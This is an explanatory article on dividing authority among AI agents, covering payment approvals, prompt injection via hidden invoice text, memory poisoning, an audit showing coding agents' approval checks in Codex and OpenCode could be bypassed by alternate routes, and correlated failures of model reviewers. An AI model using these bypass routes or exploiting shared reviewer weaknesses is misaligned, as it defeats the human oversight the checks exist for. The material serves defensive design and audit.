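# Splitting authority across separate roles to protect AI decision systems from compromise

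## What does it mean to split authority, and what should it protect against?

Separation of duties requires at least two roles, held by different parties, to contribute to a sensitive action. Accountants have long used it, for example by not letting the clerk who enters a bill also sign the cheque. Computer scientists adopted the idea in the 1970s, and engineers now apply it to AI agents, which are systems built around a language model that can send money, delete files or change records on someone's behalf. In joint guidance on adopting these agents, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts describe the agents as increasingly part of mission-critical environments (CISA, 2026).

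When a company lets an AI system pay its suppliers, each invoice involves four duties. The first is proposing a payment, which means reading the invoice and drafting an order with a payee, an account number and an amount. The second is approving or rejecting the draft after comparing it with the purchase order and the delivery note. The third is paying, which means sending the order to the bank with the company's credentials. The fourth is recording the payment in the ledger and matching the ledger against the bank statement.

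Suppose one agent holds all four duties and an attacker compromises it, so that it serves the attacker's aim instead of its assigned task. It drafts a payment of $48,000 to the attacker's account, approves its own draft, sends the payment, and enters it in the ledger as office furniture. The ledger and the bank statement agree, so the monthly check finds nothing wrong. If each duty had a separate holder, an attacker who compromised only one of them could do much less.

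| Compromised role | What it can do alone | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Draft a payment to a false account | Get the draft past an approver who checks the purchase order |
| Approve | Accept a bad draft if one arrives, or refuse good ones | Draft a payment or send one |
| Pay | Delay or drop payments | Send money without an approval, or change the account number |
| Record | Hide or misstate a payment afterwards | Move money |

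The payer's limits hold only if something outside the payer enforces them. The payer has the bank credentials, so a compromised payer could send money anywhere unless the bank, or a component in front of it, refuses orders that lack an approval. The approval must also specify the account and the amount, or the payer could change them after approval. *L3M* (2026) addresses the same problem for programs in a software framework for running AI agents. There, an approval specifies the exact bytes that will run, and the party that wrote them does not run them.

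Keeping the recording duty separate does little to prevent theft, because money can move without a ledger entry, but it helps the company catch a theft afterwards. The arrangement fails if an attacker compromises both the proposer and the approver, since an honest payer will then carry out the order. Among people, needing an accomplice also deters theft, because a conspiracy is more likely to be discovered. That deterrent probably does not apply to AI agents, which have no job to lose, but the attacker still has to fool two systems instead of one.

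### Where the rule comes from

Computer security got its version of the rule in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed "separation of privilege" among eight design principles. They argued that a mechanism requiring two keys is more robust than one requiring a single key, because different programs, organisations or people can each hold one. A single accident, deception or disloyal insider is then not enough to expose the information. They credited the observation to the computer scientist Roger Needham, and gave as examples bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command. Because the principle already allowed programs to hold keys, applying it to AI agents extends it less than one might expect.

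Nuclear launch is the best-known use of the two-person rule, under which nobody may carry out a critical operation alone. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, each of two officers can open only one of the two locks on the safe that holds the codes for authenticating an order. They then turn two keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both, and the crew of another launch centre has to turn its keys as well. These measures guard against a rogue or mistaken officer. They do not guard against a bad order from the top, because the US president can order a launch alone and the crew checks only whether the order is authentic.

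David Clark and David Wilson applied the rule to business computing in 1987 with a model of data integrity, meaning that the records in a system stay correct and match the goods and money they describe. According to *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997), Clark and Wilson treated separation of duty as one of two main defences against fraud and error. They split a process into steps and gave each step to a different person. Whoever certifies a program that changes the data may not run it. They also suggested choosing the people for an operation at random, so that people who want to collude can't count on being assigned together. The model was hard to maintain because a security administrator had to remember many of these constraints and apply them by hand.

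The rule is now standard guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it as control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Under AC-5, an organisation documents which duties need separating and sets access rights to match. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", which implies that two insiders working together may still get through. NIST adds that the staff who administer access rights should not also administer the audit functions, and that violations can span several systems. For instance, an agent that cannot approve payments in the accounting software might still be able to do so by replying to an email.

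NIST has not yet published its adaptation of the catalogue for AI agents. The project took its current title, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST proposes separate guidelines for single agents and multi-agent systems, but as of October 20, 2026, the only outline available was for predictive AI.

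### Static and dynamic separation

The simplest way to divide duties is static separation, in which a person may never hold both roles. If Ana can propose payments, she can never approve one. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri define the policy by a minimum number of users, *k*. No group of fewer than *k* users may together hold all the permissions that a sensitive task needs. If Ana can propose and record payments while Ben can approve and pay them, the company meets the policy when *k* is two but not when *k* is three.

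Simon and Zurko judged static separation too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles, such as when a colleague is ill or the office has only three employees. Dynamic separation lets a person hold both roles but not act in both on the same transaction. For example, Ana may propose the furniture invoice and approve the cleaning invoice, and Ben may do the reverse.

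What a dynamic rule prevents depends on its exact wording. In the simplest variant that Simon and Zurko describe, a user may belong to both roles but may not be active in both at once. Ana could then propose an invoice in the morning, switch roles, and approve it in the afternoon. Object-based separation prevents this by barring users from acting on anything they have already acted on. It can be too strict, since Ana can no longer correct a typing error in her own draft. Simon and Zurko therefore added history-based separation, in which the system tracks who did what to each item and stops any one person from doing every step on the same item. This rule alone would still let Ana propose and approve a payment as long as Ben sends it, so whoever writes the policy has to specify which steps the same person may not perform on the same item.

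*ContextNest* (2026), a design for governing the documents that AI agents draw on, is a current AI example of the dynamic form. In its governed mode, reviewers may approve documents for AI use, but never a version they wrote. The check runs in the programming interface that changes a document's status, not in the user interface, so a modified client program cannot skip it.

The staffing objection to static separation is much weaker for AI agents, because a company can start a second agent in seconds. But two accounts can belong to the same party. An account-holder of this kind is called a principal, meaning a person, AI agent or program that holds authority and to which others can trace the use of that authority. Saltzer and Schroeder called it "the unit of accountability". Simon and Zurko wanted systems to group all the principals that belong to one user, because the aim is to divide duties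 between users. The same problem arises when one operator runs two agents.

### Why an agent can take orders from an invoice

Division matters partly because a company cannot rely on its agent to ignore a crook's instructions, and this is because of how agents work. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that act for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. A language model takes in text and produces more text. The software around it first gives it the company's instructions, the task, and a list of tools such as "read email", "look up supplier" and "send payment". The model writes a plan and a request to read the inbox. The software carries out the request and adds the email, including the invoice, to the text so far. The model continues from this longer text, requests another tool, and goes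 on until it reports that the job is done.

The model receives everything in that growing text as a single stream of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only ever predicts the next token and has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Older technologies had a similar weakness that has since been fixed. Telephone switches once took their control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could work the switch by whistling into the phone. A new signalling system fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts. Database programmers can use parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine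 never treats a customer's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent of either fix, and David C thinks there may never be a complete one.

Making agents ignore all instructions in what they read would not help either. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that tool documentation also changes an agent's behaviour, and is supposed to. They distinguish useful instructions from attacks by where the text came from and how much it changes the task. Even an ordinary invoice contains instructions to pay a certain amount to a certain account within 30 days. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits outside it, whether a forbidden action stems from an attacker, a model error or a misaligned objective. Separation of duties is one way to set such limits.

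### Three threats and where they enter

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the screening system to approve it for interview. A fraudster can do the same to the payment system by sending a PDF invoice with a line of white text saying that the supplier has changed banks, that the payment should go to the account below, and that the invoice should be marked as already checked. The attack needs only one document and enters through whichever role reads it, usually the proposer.

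Poisoning means corrupting the training data, stored memory or document collection that a system uses to make decisions. A fraudster who gets a false account number into the supplier file in March can send an invoice with nothing suspicious in it in June, and the agent will look up the supplier and pay the wrong account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real case involving ChatGPT's Mac application, in which a malicious document or website used prompt injection to plant instructions in the application's long-term memory. The poisoned memory then caused the application to send all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, packed into the web address of an invisible image.

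Institutional pressure occurs when an employer, client or operator pushes for a decision that the system's rules or evidence do not support. Suppose a finance director wants a consultant's invoice paid before the quarter closes, although nobody can find a contract. The director can give the order, repeat it after a refusal, or change the approval rule, all without using hidden text or a false record.

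Because these threats enter at different points, a division that stops one may do nothing against another. An approver that sees only the drafted payment and the supplier file, never the PDF, is not directly exposed to hidden text in the invoice. It finds that the account number differs from the one on file and refuses the payment. But if the fraudster has poisoned the supplier file, the draft and the file agree, and the approver passes the payment. A second source, such as a phone call to the number in the signed contract, would help there. Neither measure stops the finance director, who is in charge of the agents and of the clerk who makes the call. To resist the director, the approver needs a different superior, but that does not protect against hidden text in an invoice.

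The same unevenness appears in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a design in which some components propose actions and another decides whether to authorise them. Two people must sign any change to the rules, so a compromised agent cannot rewrite them. But if an agent falsifies the context it passes on, the rule-checker will return a false verdict even when it is working correctly.

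### Least privilege and extra agents

Saltzer and Schroeder list least privilege right after separation of privilege, and NIST lists it right after AC-5, which may be why people confuse the two. Least privilege means giving each user and program only the permissions its task requires. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent whose task is to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should only be able to open that issue and write in the comment box. It then cannot delete the project, but it can still write anything in the box. Similarly, an agent that can only pay invoices satisfies least privilege, but it can pay a fraudulent invoice without anyone else's approval. Conversely, two administrators with sweeping rights who must both sign every payment have separated their duties without following least privilege.

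Each principle depends on the other. If the proposer also has unrestricted bank credentials that it does not need, it can bypass the approver, and the approval step offers no protection.

Splitting authority requires agents with different powers, not just several agents. A company might run one agent for European suppliers and one for Asian suppliers, each able to draft, approve and pay. This divides the workload but gives each agent full authority, so an attacker has two targets and needs to compromise only one. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites Microsoft's example from financial services, where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. It also relays an industry warning that a person cannot approve their own request, but agents can, "by routing through each other". If the proposer can write the approver's instructions, the approval provides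 no protection. Even an approver that the proposer cannot influence adds less protection than it seems to if both have the same blind spots.

*L3M* applies some splits to every agent automatically. For example, an agent can grant permissions to the agents it creates, but never to itself. *L3M* also supports optional splits, such as keeping the agent that builds a program separate from the agent that runs it, but these protect only the users who set them up.

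## How can one tell whether authority is really divided?

Authority over payments is divided only if the smallest group that can get a payment made, by any route the system allows, has more than one member. A company can call its agents proposer, approver and payer and still leave one of them able to send money alone. Job titles, permission settings and approval screens show only the intended process. To find the smallest group, an auditor has to start from the payment and work backwards.

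### The theory for human staff

Li and colleagues studied the problem with a purchasing task that has four steps: ordering goods, matching the invoice to the order, checking the delivery and authorising payment. The policy requires at least three people for the whole task, and nobody may both order and pay. Two employees who hold all four permissions between them would break the three-person rule, even if neither could both order and pay.

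Companies usually enforce such a policy with rules that nobody may hold two particular roles at once. Li and colleagues treat these rules as a mechanism, distinct from the policy, because their effect depends on which permissions each role carries. If an administrator puts all four permissions into one role, rules against combining roles won't help. Checking who holds which permissions at a single moment can also mislead. An employee might place an order, lose the ordering permission, gain the payment permission and then pay for the same order, without ever holding both permissions at once.

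A two-person policy is easy to check directly, by looking for any user who has every permission. For a policy that requires *k* people, one has to check every group of *k* − 1 users, and the work grows exponentially with *k*. Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. This matters less in practice because two-person policies are the most common kind.

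Sometimes a policy has to specify who must take part as well as how many people. Li and Wang, in *Beyond Separation of Duty*, developed a formal language for such policies. It can express the difference between "a manager and a clerk", which one person holding both jobs could satisfy, and "a manager and a different person who is a clerk". In their main example, a security officer requires two managers to take part whenever the company releases a classified document to a business partner. Receiving the request, fetching the document, preparing it and sending it involve no managers, so the system designer adds two approval steps and requires different managers to perform them. Real workflows have branches and loops, so someone also has to verify that no route skips the approvals. Li and Wang left automating that check to future work.

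*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) takes an existing AI agent product with particular settings and works out which groups could bring about each of a long list of outcomes, rather than starting with a policy and checking whether a company meets it.

### How AuthorityLens works

The auditor first lists the outcomes that matter, such as money arriving in a supplier's account. Chen and colleagues call this list an authority portfolio. Requesting and approving the payment contribute to that outcome but are not outcomes themselves, so the auditor leaves them off the list. Listing only outcomes keeps the audit from depending on which tool or menu an agent uses.

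Next, the auditor holds the configuration (the settings and authorisation rules) constant and identifies the principals. Agents may start and stop while the configuration stays the same. Software that follows fixed rules does not count as a principal. For example, a rule that blocks every payment above $10,000 prevents some outcomes, but it does not add a participant to the payments it allows.

The auditor then looks for groups that could achieve each outcome if all their members cooperated. A group is sufficient if its members need nobody else. A sufficient group is a minimal sufficient coalition if removing any member would leave the rest unable to achieve the outcome. If Ana can pay an invoice alone, then Ana and Ben together are sufficient but not minimal.

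The auditor repeats this for every situation that the configuration allows and collects all the coalitions found. A single situation with weaker rules can reduce the size of the smallest coalition. Suppose a payment needs a proposer, an approver and a payer, but the software waives approval whenever the approver is offline. The smallest coalition for a payment then has two members, the proposer and the payer, even if the approver is rarely offline.

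Three measures summarise the result. In the formulas below, *N* is the number of outcomes on the list and *R* is the number that some coalition can reach. For an outcome *x*, *m*(*x*) is the size of the smallest coalition that can reach it, and *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest such coalition that includes principal *p*.

System Authority = *R* / *N*

Authority Separation = the sum of *m*(*x*) over the reachable outcomes, divided by *R*

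Principal Authority of *p* = the sum of 1/*d*(*p*, *x*) over all outcomes, divided by *N*

If *p* belongs to no minimal coalition for an outcome, that outcome adds 0 to *p*'s score. A principal therefore gets 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 for joining a group that could achieve the outcome without it.

Suppose, for example, that the invoice system's list has four outcomes: money reaches an outside account, a supplier's account number changes in the supplier file, a new entry appears in the ledger, and the company's bank account closes. Suppose also that changing the supplier file requires both the proposer and the approver, and that nobody in the system can close the bank account.

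| | One agent with every duty | Four separate holders | Four holders, but the bank accepts unapproved orders from the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money reaches an outside account | agent | proposer + approver + payer | payer |
| Account number changes | agent | proposer + approver | proposer + approver |
| Ledger entry appears | agent | recorder | recorder |
| Bank account closes | nobody | nobody | nobody |
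| System Authority | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Authority Separation | (1+1+1)/3 = 1.00 | (3+2+1)/3 = 2.00 | (1+2+1)/3 = 1.33 |

The system can do the same things in all three columns. Dividing the duties doubles the average number of principals who must take part, but the bank's laxness then undoes most of that increase. When the bank is lax, the approver may still receive every draft and click "approve", but the approval is no longer necessary.

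With four separate holders, the proposer and the approver each have a Principal Authority of (1/3 + 1/2)/4, or about 0.21. The payer has (1/3)/4, or 0.08, and the recorder has 1/4, or 0.25. When the bank stops requiring approvals, the payer's authority rises to 0.25, and the proposer's and approver's each fall to 0.125.

The recorder has the highest score in the properly divided system, even though it cannot move money, because the formula gives a ledger entry the same weight as a payment. Chen and colleagues weight outcomes equally to make systems comparable, but they note that the outcomes are not equally harmful or likely. Their method also works with other weights. If the payment counts for 70% and the other three outcomes for 10% each, the recorder drops to 0.10, while the payer rises to 0.23 and the proposer and approver to 0.28. A company auditing its own agents should probably choose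 weights like these, or just look at the coalitions for the few outcomes it fears most.

### Thirteen configurations of three coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied the method to three coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer: OpenAI's Codex, Anomaly's OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. Their list has 599 outcomes, including reading a protected file, deploying software, revoking access to a database and cancelling a customer's order. The criteria for completion are strict. For instance, replacing a credential counts only if the new one works and the old one no longer does.

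They inspected the source code of versions they obtained in August 2026 and ran the operations in test environments with synthetic data. They supplied the approvals themselves, so the results show whose approval an action needs but not how often a reviewer would give it.

| Configuration | Reachable outcomes | Need one principal | Need two | Need three | Authority Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
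| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Approve for me | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini CLI, Default + model reviewer | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 |
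| Gemini CLI, Auto-edit + model reviewer | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo + model reviewer | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan + model reviewer | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in Codex. The sandbox, which the operating system enforces, limits what the agent can access, normally to the files in its current workspace. The approval policy determines when the agent has to stop and ask, for example before it leaves the sandbox. The user answers in "Ask for approval" mode, and a separate reviewing agent called Guardian answers in "Approve for me" mode. OpenAI's reason for using a separate agent is that one built to finish the task is under pressure to treat an approval as another obstacle. Both modes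 use the same sandbox, so it makes sense that their scores match. Full Access removes both layers.

Switching Codex to Full Access removes the need for a second principal everywhere but adds very little reach. Only two of the 599 outcomes are new: changing a password and activating a group membership, both within a session that is already running. Another 279 outcomes no longer need a second principal, so the share of reachable outcomes that the assistant can achieve alone rises from 53% to 100%.

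Chen and colleagues found that OpenCode's two modes, Build and Plan, reach the same 537 outcomes, and that a single agent can achieve every one of them. OpenCode's documentation describes Build as the default coding agent and Plan as a mode that explores and plans without editing normal project files. Plan blocks the built-in editing tool but leaves the shell available, a text interface that can run almost any program on the computer, including programs that change files. Plan can also hand work to other agents that have the shell. An agent in Plan can therefore still edit files without the built-in tool. The user's Principal Authority in OpenCode is zero, since no outcome on the study's list requires the user's consent.

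Gemini CLI also has a Plan mode, but this one removes the shell, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. Its Authority Separation is only 1.092, lower than in Default mode, because most of what remains is reading that the agent can do alone. Plan would seem the riskier mode from that number alone, so the two system measures have to be read together.

In Gemini CLI's other modes, the user and a model reviewer form separate layers. Default mode requires the user's confirmation for 473 outcomes, Auto-edit for 382 and Yolo for seven. Turning on the model reviewer adds a necessary principal to nearly every outcome. In Default mode, the average number of necessary principals rises from 1.857 to 2.837, with no change in what the system can do. Eleven outcomes are exceptions because the agent achieves them before the request reaches the reviewer.

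By this measure, Yolo with the model reviewer (1.993) is more divided than Default with a human user (1.857), but that does not make it safer. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as one principal, however careless it is and however much it shares with the agent it reviews, so a reviewer that approves everything raises the score as much as a good one does. They acknowledge that people accept most permission prompts.

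### Replication and separation

A company that adds an agent separates authority if an existing agent now needs the new one's contribution to do what it could previously do alone. If the new agent can do alone what an existing agent could already do alone, the company has replicated authority instead.

Principal Authority distinguishes replication from separation because only separation lowers the existing agent's score. In Gemini CLI's Yolo mode, the assistant scores 0.916. With the model reviewer on, it scores 0.468 and the reviewer scores 0.450. In Codex, the assistant scores 1.000 under Full Access. In "Ask for approval" mode, it achieves 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so it scores (318 + 279/2)/599, or 0.764.

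Principal Authority scores do not add up to a fixed total, unlike those of the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in game theory. Suppose A can make a payment alone, and B and C can make one together. The Shapley value gives A two-thirds of the credit and B and C one-sixth each. Principal Authority gives A a score of 1 and B and C 1/2 each. Principal Authority seems better for security, because A's power to empty the account does not shrink when B and C become able to empty it together.

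An agent that starts another agent usually replicates its own authority, because the new agent inherits its permissions. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex's sub-agents inherit the current sandbox policy. Codex also applies any approval settings the user changed during the session, even if the sub-agent's own file has different defaults. Chen and colleagues found that each eligible sub-agent has the same score as the main assistant. The parent does not act as a check on its sub-agent either, because the sub-agent needs nothing more from the parent once it has the task. Users can avoid full replication by giving a particular sub-agent less access. For example, OpenAI lets them mark one as read-only.

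According to OpenCode's documentation, a sub-agent currently uses its own configured permissions, not a restricted copy of its parent's. This can leave the sub-agent with more authority than its parent. For example, the Build agent needs the user's approval to open a file of secret settings with the built-in reading tool, but the Explore sub-agent does not. Explore's stated job is to search and read files without editing them, but it has shell access, so it can achieve all 537 outcomes alone, just as Build can.

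Gemini CLI's sub-agents vary more. Generalist matches the main assistant wherever the shell is available. Investigator can only read and search, and scores 0.115 without the model reviewer. CLI Help can only consult documentation and scores zero. These differences depend on which tools each sub-agent receives, which its name does not reliably indicate.

Reviewers can also replicate authority. Codex's Guardian scores 0.457, about twice the user's 0.233, because it can run commands as well as approve them. OpenAI's engineers gave it a read-only profile, but that profile restricts only changes to files. Guardian could still change the state of an open terminal or cancel a pending database transaction through an existing connection. In total, it is a necessary second principal for 279 outcomes, but for 134 others it is an additional principal that could act alone, without the assistant.

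A company can make a similar mistake by hiring a second approver and accepting either one's signature. The smallest coalition for a payment still has three members and nobody's score changes, but if one approver rejects a fraudster's invoice, the fraudster can now try the other. To separate authority further, the company would have to require both signatures.

### Checks on requests and limits on resources

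Chen and colleagues argue that a control can change authority only by removing routes to an outcome or by adding necessary principals to the routes that remain. A designer who wants to make an outcome unreachable has to close every route to it. If the aim is to require two principals, the designer has to find every route that one principal can complete alone, then either close it or add a second principal. Blocking one tool doesn't help if another tool gives the same result.

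This is why it matters whether a control inspects requests or limits resources. A request check examines what an agent asks to do, then allows it or refers it to a reviewer. A resource limit restricts what the agent's programs can reach once they are running. In the invoice system, software that sends every form labelled "payment" to the approver is a request check. It fails if the agent can make the same transfer with a form labelled "refund". If the bank will pay only accounts on an approved list, that is a resource limit, and it applies however the form is labelled.

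Eight of the 599 outcomes test this with file deletions, five inside the assistant's workspace and three outside it. Codex has a request check that recognises certain deletion commands and refers them to the user or Guardian. Chen and colleagues found that the assistant could carry out the same deletions by routes that the check did not cover. It therefore did not need the reviewer's approval for the five deletions inside the workspace. The sandbox still blocked the three outside it, so the assistant had to get approval for those. Under Full Access, which has no sandbox, Codex refuses the commands outright when the assistant submits them directly, but the assistant could complete all eight deletions by another route.

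OpenCode also refers some operations on files outside the workspace to the user. The check depends on how the agent words the command, and OpenCode has no sandbox to stop a reworded command that gets past it. One agent could therefore complete all eight deletions alone. The same weakness affected twelve outcomes in total, including copying and moving files. Avoiding the request check removed the user altogether in OpenCode, whereas in Codex it removed the second principal only inside the workspace.

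Counting approval prompts can overstate how divided authority is, even when nobody is trying to avoid a check. Installing a software package in Codex, for instance, may trigger a review because the installer normally writes temporary files outside the workspace. An assistant that puts those files inside the workspace can install the package without approval. Chen and colleagues found eight outcomes for which the usual method required a review but another legitimate method did not.

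They may have missed other routes. A missed route can only add to the groups able to achieve an outcome, so the true System Authority may be higher than they report, and the true number of principals needed for any given outcome may be lower. In Codex, 279 is therefore an upper limit on how many of the 597 outcomes known to be reachable need two principals. The average number of principals needed could move either way, because a newly found route might make a previously unreachable outcome reachable, but only for a group of three. The reported Principal Authority is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

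The figures also apply only to the versions that Chen and colleagues examined. The researchers privately reported the weaknesses in the request checks to OpenAI and OpenCode on September 25, 2026, and any fix would change some of the coalitions. A new tool or a changed default could also change them, so a company that relies on such an audit has to repeat it when the product changes.

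## How much does a second approver add if both share the same weaknesses?

*AuthorityLens* counts the required approvers, but a second approver stops fewer bad payments the more often both make the same mistake. Correlated failure is the tendency of several roles to fail on the same case because they share a model, a source or a superior.

### The arithmetic for two approvers

Suppose a payment needs two approvals, and each approver wrongly passes a bad payment with probability *p*. If their errors are unrelated, both pass it with probability *p*². If their errors have correlation *r*, both pass it with probability

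*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The correlation is 0 when one approver's mistake is no clue to the other's, and 1 when they always err on the same payments. With *p* at 10%, the results are:

| Correlation *r* | Bad payments that pass both approvers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 10% |

If the first approver passes a bad payment, the second also passes it with probability *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). At a correlation of 0.3 that is 37%, so the second approver catches 63% of the bad payments the first one missed, compared with 90% if the two were independent.

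Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version for approvers with different error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When both approvers must agree, they let through no more bad payments than the better one would alone, unless the first becomes careless because the second is there. Otherwise, at worst, the second approver adds only delay and extra refusals.

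### What an attacker does to the correlation

These percentages are averages over all bad payments, but a competent fraudster picks payments that are more likely to pass. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) illustrates the difference with a simple model in which some share of cases fools every model at once and each model errs independently on the rest. With *p* at 10% and *r* at 0.3, about 3.2% of bad payments fool both approvers for a shared reason, and each approver passes 7% of the others.

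A fraudster who knows nothing about the approvers gets 3.7% of his invoices through. Suppose he then discovers a weakness they share, such as trusting any invoice that quotes a genuine purchase-order number. If he successfully exploits it in half of his attempts, about 50% of his invoices get through, and the correlation between the approvers' errors on them rises to 0.87. The second approver adds less protection as he gets better at exploiting the weakness.

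An attacker may not need access to both approvers to find a weakness they share. If he can rent the model behind the first one, he can rewrite an invoice until that model accepts it. At a correlation of 0.3, the second approver would pass such an invoice 37% of the time, so he would need about three of them on average to get one past both, compared with ten if the second approver were independent.

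### The cost of more signatures

Every required approver also refuses some good payments. If three approvers must all agree, and each wrongly refuses 5% of good payments independently of the others, together they block about 14.3% of good payments. Approvers that wrongly refuse the same payments block fewer in total than approvers that refuse different ones. However, a new approver that blocks no additional good payments may simply be duplicating the existing one's decisions.

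A *k*-of-*n* rule lets a payment through when at least *k* of *n* approvers accept it, which balances the two kinds of error. The table keeps the same error rates, with approvers wrongly accepting 10% of bad payments and wrongly refusing 5% of good ones. The column for correlated errors uses Chen's model, and the last column assumes that wrongful refusals are independent.

| Rule | Bad payments passed, independent errors | Bad payments passed, correlation 0.3 | Good payments refused |
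|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 3.7% | 9.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 3.3% | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 22.2% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of three approvers to agree passes fewer bad payments and causes fewer false denials than a single approver, even when their errors are correlated, but it lets an attacker choose which two to fool. If the approvers share a weakness, requiring a third signature lowers the share of bad payments passed only from 3.7% to 3.3% and raises false denials by almost half. Adding more approvers with the same weakness could never bring that share below 3.2%. Requiring all three to approve looks much better if their errors are independent.

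Requiring both approvers to agree makes most sense where refusing is safe. Swedish State Railways used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red whenever the programs disagreed, as Knight and Leveson recount in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). A company that can wait a day to pay an invoice could similarly send every disagreement between its approvers to a person.

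### Programs written separately

Engineers once hoped to get independence by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They asked students at two universities to write programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more tests and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

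Six of the programs never failed, and the others each passed more than 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Had the failures been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs, and all the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined in their preliminary analysis occurred in programs from both universities. Several students, for example, checked whether three points lay on a straight line but overlooked one of the possible arrangements. The students probably made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder than others. They had not copied from each other, and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification.

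They concluded only that the method's reliability could be well below what the theory predicted, not that the method was useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) reached a similar result in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, when they repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 48 programs that passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many contained the same geometrical mistake, though they were written in different languages and by different agents.

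Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no group failed more than 419 times. Within each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on that same number of inputs, 419. Voting seems to have removed the errors that only one program made and left the shared ones, which an attacker would look for.

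### Language models as judges

Language models have much more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

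The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err. It differs from the *r* in the formula, which measures whether they err on the same questions. For approvers, *r* is the number that matters, because the only way to be wrong about a bad payment is to approve it.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly different models' errors are correlated. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With that correlation, two approvers who each pass 10% of bad payments would both pass 4.5% of them.

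Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel. For *n* judges with average correlation *r*, this is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if they were independent. Ambiguous items may exaggerate the problem, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

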